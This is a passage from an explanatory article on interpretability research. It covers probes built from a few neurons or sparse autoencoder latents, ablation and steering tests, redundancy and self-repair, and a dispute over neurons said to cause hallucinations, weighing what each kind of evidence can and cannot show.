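They compared this simple method with more elaborate ones, including ranking neurons by their L1-penalised weights and an exact search for the best set. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the positive examples and raises few false alarms. With one neuron, the simple method averaged 0.83, about the same as the exact search. With eight neurons, it reached 0.89 and the L1 ranking reached 0.91. The simple method took 0.3 seconds, while the exact search took 53. Eight randomly chosen neurons already scored 0.76, so information about these properties is spread widely through the network. A high score for a few selected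 neurons is therefore weak evidence that they have a special role.

A neuron that identifies a phrase accurately in a probe's training data may also respond to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each separated "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a much larger collection of text, the same neurons were also active for many unrelated phrases. The probe's training data contained no such phrases, so its accuracy could not reveal this. The sum of three of these neurons' activations did separate "social security" from everything else the researchers observed. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

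Other neurons fitted their labels better. One was active for French text, and another for the word "return" only in code in the programming language Go. To test whether the network used the French neuron, the researchers set its activation to zero and measured how well the network predicted the next word. In the smallest model, the loss rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other languages. In the largest model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

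Even an accurate probe can lead to the wrong description of a neuron. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport were active for almost anything related to that sport, and the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity in ordinary text. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

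When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, the network's answers to questions about these facts hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the network may have computed the fact earlier, so that these neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder latents

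If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, it makes sense to look for those combinations first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the activation vector h by

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction and the activations zⱼ of the latents are mostly zero for any one input. There can be a million latents, and many of them seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. A short list of latents might therefore be both more accurate and more readable than a short list of neurons.

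Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by AI. For each task, they computed the latents' activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on them. This selection excludes most pure suppressors, because a latent with the same average in both classes is unlikely to be selected.

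The competing probes, which included logistic regression with an L2 penalty and four other standard methods, used the network's activations directly. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers selected the method with the best validation score for each task and measured its performance on test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding SAE probes to the methods available slightly lowered test performance on average, so some of these 14 results were probably due to chance in the validation data. SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when the training data had very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The researchers had expected them to be more useful in these conditions, because starting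 from meaningful concepts should help when data are poor. The results were similar for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one). When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent did not activate on the French translation of "living room", so its description as a detector of living rooms was too broad.

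Kantamneni and colleagues also asked whether irrelevant latents explained the poor results. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest class differences, had one language model describe them and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then dropped the lowest-ranked latents. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, pruning lowered the AUC by 0.077. (The main text has "increases", but its conclusion that this task needs all eight latents makes sense only for a decrease, and the appendix lists the task as a failure of pruning.)

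These gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the texts, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The descriptions also did not reliably show which latents would be useful. The model ranked a latent for "scientific experiments and laboratory equipment" last for the living-room task, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65.

SAE probes did help the researchers find faults in datasets. One latent that predicted whether AI had written a text was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often with a space. Another latent, active on ungrammatical text, conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled for grammaticality. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the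 labels.

Ordinary logistic regression could have led to both discoveries. Where it disagreed most confidently with CoLA's labels, the labels were also mostly wrong, and when the researchers applied the AI-text probe to millions of tokens from other sources, it responded most strongly to punctuation. With SAEs, however, researchers can look up existing descriptions of the latents instead of interpreting a new probe, and a list of latents can separate several cues that one dense probe mixes together. The single grammar latent also agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels.

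An earlier favourable result for SAE probes may have depended on a weak comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that also combined information from all tokens.

Researchers still use sparse probes to evaluate SAEs. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the accuracy of probes with 1, 20 and 100 latents on four text classification tasks. Such scores measure how much information about a label a few latents contain, but they cannot establish whether the network uses those latents. A network could use a latent that makes a mediocre probe, and a dense probe could succeed by combining information that the network never combines.

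### When one concept spreads over several latents

Training an SAE can itself distort a list of latents. In feature splitting, a general concept breaks up into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the network's behaviour depends on punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but misses some cases. For example, a latent for numbers may stop responding to dates once another latent specialises in dates.

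The sparsity penalty encourages this, for the same reason that the lasso can replace two useful features with one that resembles their sum. Suppose the network represents "number" and "date" by perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and the activation for a date is a + b. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both, for a total L1 penalty of 2. If the date latent instead has the direction (a + b)/√2, it alone can reproduce the activation with a strength of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to the same value and leaves the number latent at zero. *C²R* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind, both for L1 penalties and for SAEs that fix the number of active latents.

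A probe for numbers that uses only the number latent will then miss every date. Adding the date latent fixes this, but the probe now uses two latents even though the network has a single direction for numbers. The number of latents a probe needs therefore depends partly on how the SAE divided up the activations.

### Testing the claim by changing the network

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit while the network is running. The unit can be a neuron or an SAE latent. The three most common changes are ablation, which sets the unit to zero or to its average value, steering, which adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the activations, and patching, which copies the unit's value from another input. An ablation test has five steps:

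1. Choose an output that the claim is about, such as the probability of the correct answer, and inputs on which the unit should matter.
2. Run the network and record the output.
3. Run it again up to the layer that contains the unit, and remove the unit's contribution. For an SAE latent, this means replacing h with h − zⱼdⱼ, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reproduce.
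4. Let the remaining layers compute a new output from the changed activation, and compare it with the original.
5. Repeat the test with random units from the same layer, and on inputs where the unit should not matter.

The last step is necessary because any change can produce activations the network never encountered in training, and these may disrupt the network regardless of what the unit represents.

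A small example shows why the probe's weights cannot replace this test. Suppose that two neurons always have the same value on ordinary inputs, h₁ = h₂, and that the network's output is

F = h₂ + c(h₁ − h₂).

On every ordinary input the bracket is zero, so the output equals h₁ whatever c is. A probe that uses only h₁, with a weight of 1, predicts the output perfectly. If both neurons equal 1 and a researcher sets h₁ to zero, the output becomes 1 − c. It stays at 1 if c = 0, falls to 0 if c = 1 and rises to 2 if c = −1. No amount of data from ordinary inputs can determine which of these will happen.

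Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the data never vary, correlations, class differences and probe weights do not in general determine even the sign of its effect. But researchers who have the network can calculate the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Multiplying each slope by the planned change in that activation and adding the results gives a good approximation of the effect if the changes are small. In the example, the slope for h₁ is c.

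Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in four combinations of language model and SAE. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the slopes correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the probes in 17–35%. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for a latent that was active only on earlier tokens. This is probably why they scored below 50%.

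In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that scores latents by their statistical association with the output, taking correlations into account, ranked one latent first. Ablating that latent hardly changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Their results on new prompts are better evidence. On those prompts, the latents they had selected by slopes had larger average effects than those selected by correlation or probe weights.

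### How redundancy hides a unit's role

If ablating a unit changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores the unit. Suppose ten neurons each equal 1 when a text is French and 0 otherwise, and the network switches to French vocabulary if their average is above 0.5. On a French text, zeroing any one neuron lowers the average to 0.9, and zeroing any four lowers it to 0.6, so neither has any effect. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore make all ten look irrelevant, although together they control whether the network switches to French vocabulary.

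*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that one unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words, but ablating it negligibly changed the network's next-word predictions. Removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output, and so from all units that carried it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

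Removing one direction may still leave the information in the activations. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, recommends checking for this by training a new probe after the ablation. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. After a researcher deletes this copy, the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y is still in the activations.

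Jiang found this pattern in networks trained on simple tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one network trained on that task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still recover the nesting depth perfectly. The drop is reasonable evidence that the network used that direction, but it doesn't show that the deletion removed the depth information.

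To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting all these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of these models, deleting only the first probe's direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02% on one task, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the model didn't use the information. In every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe was most accurate came several layers after the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so a network could still use a nonlinear copy.

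When a unit is removed, other parts of the network can also seem to compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect to find backup components. It removes the components that matter most for a task and then tests which of the others have become important. A component's importance therefore depends on which other components are still working.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is usually a counterweight that was active all along. Suppose component A adds 10 to the score for an answer, and component B always subtracts 40% of A's contribution, which leaves 6. If a researcher removes A, B subtracts nothing and the score falls to 0. The drop is 6 rather than the expected 10, as if B had made up for the other 4, but B's rule hasn't changed. Halving A's contribution would halve B's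 too, with no point at which a backup switches on. Whether the cause is repair or a counterweight, the drop after an ablation can differ greatly from what the removed component contributed.

### Neurons said to cause hallucinations

Most of these problems arise in a recent dispute about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny share of neurons, which they called H-neurons, detect and control this behaviour. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis with two other language models. They asked each question ten times and kept only those that a model answered correctly every time or never. They trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the activity of 348,160 neurons to predict which of these two kinds of question a response answered.

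For the language model Gemma 3 4B, the probes used only four to nine neurons. Their AUC for predicting whether an answer was correct was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on general web questions, so a few neurons can contain a lot of information about correctness.

The evidence that these particular neurons are special is much weaker. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the trivia data, two of the resulting lists of ten neurons typically shared about six. An L2 penalty ranked the neurons very differently, with at most a quarter of the L1 selections among its top neurons.

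Cavus and colleagues also set the nine trivia neurons to zero, which lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. The researchers conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compared zeroing the selected neurons only with the unmodified network. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. If the neurons as a group pushed the network towards false answers, one would expect zeroing them to raise accuracy.

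For a more informative comparison, Cavus and colleagues propose intervening in future work on unselected neurons strongly correlated with the selected ones. If these interventions had the same effect, the L1 penalty would have selected a few members of a larger interchangeable group.
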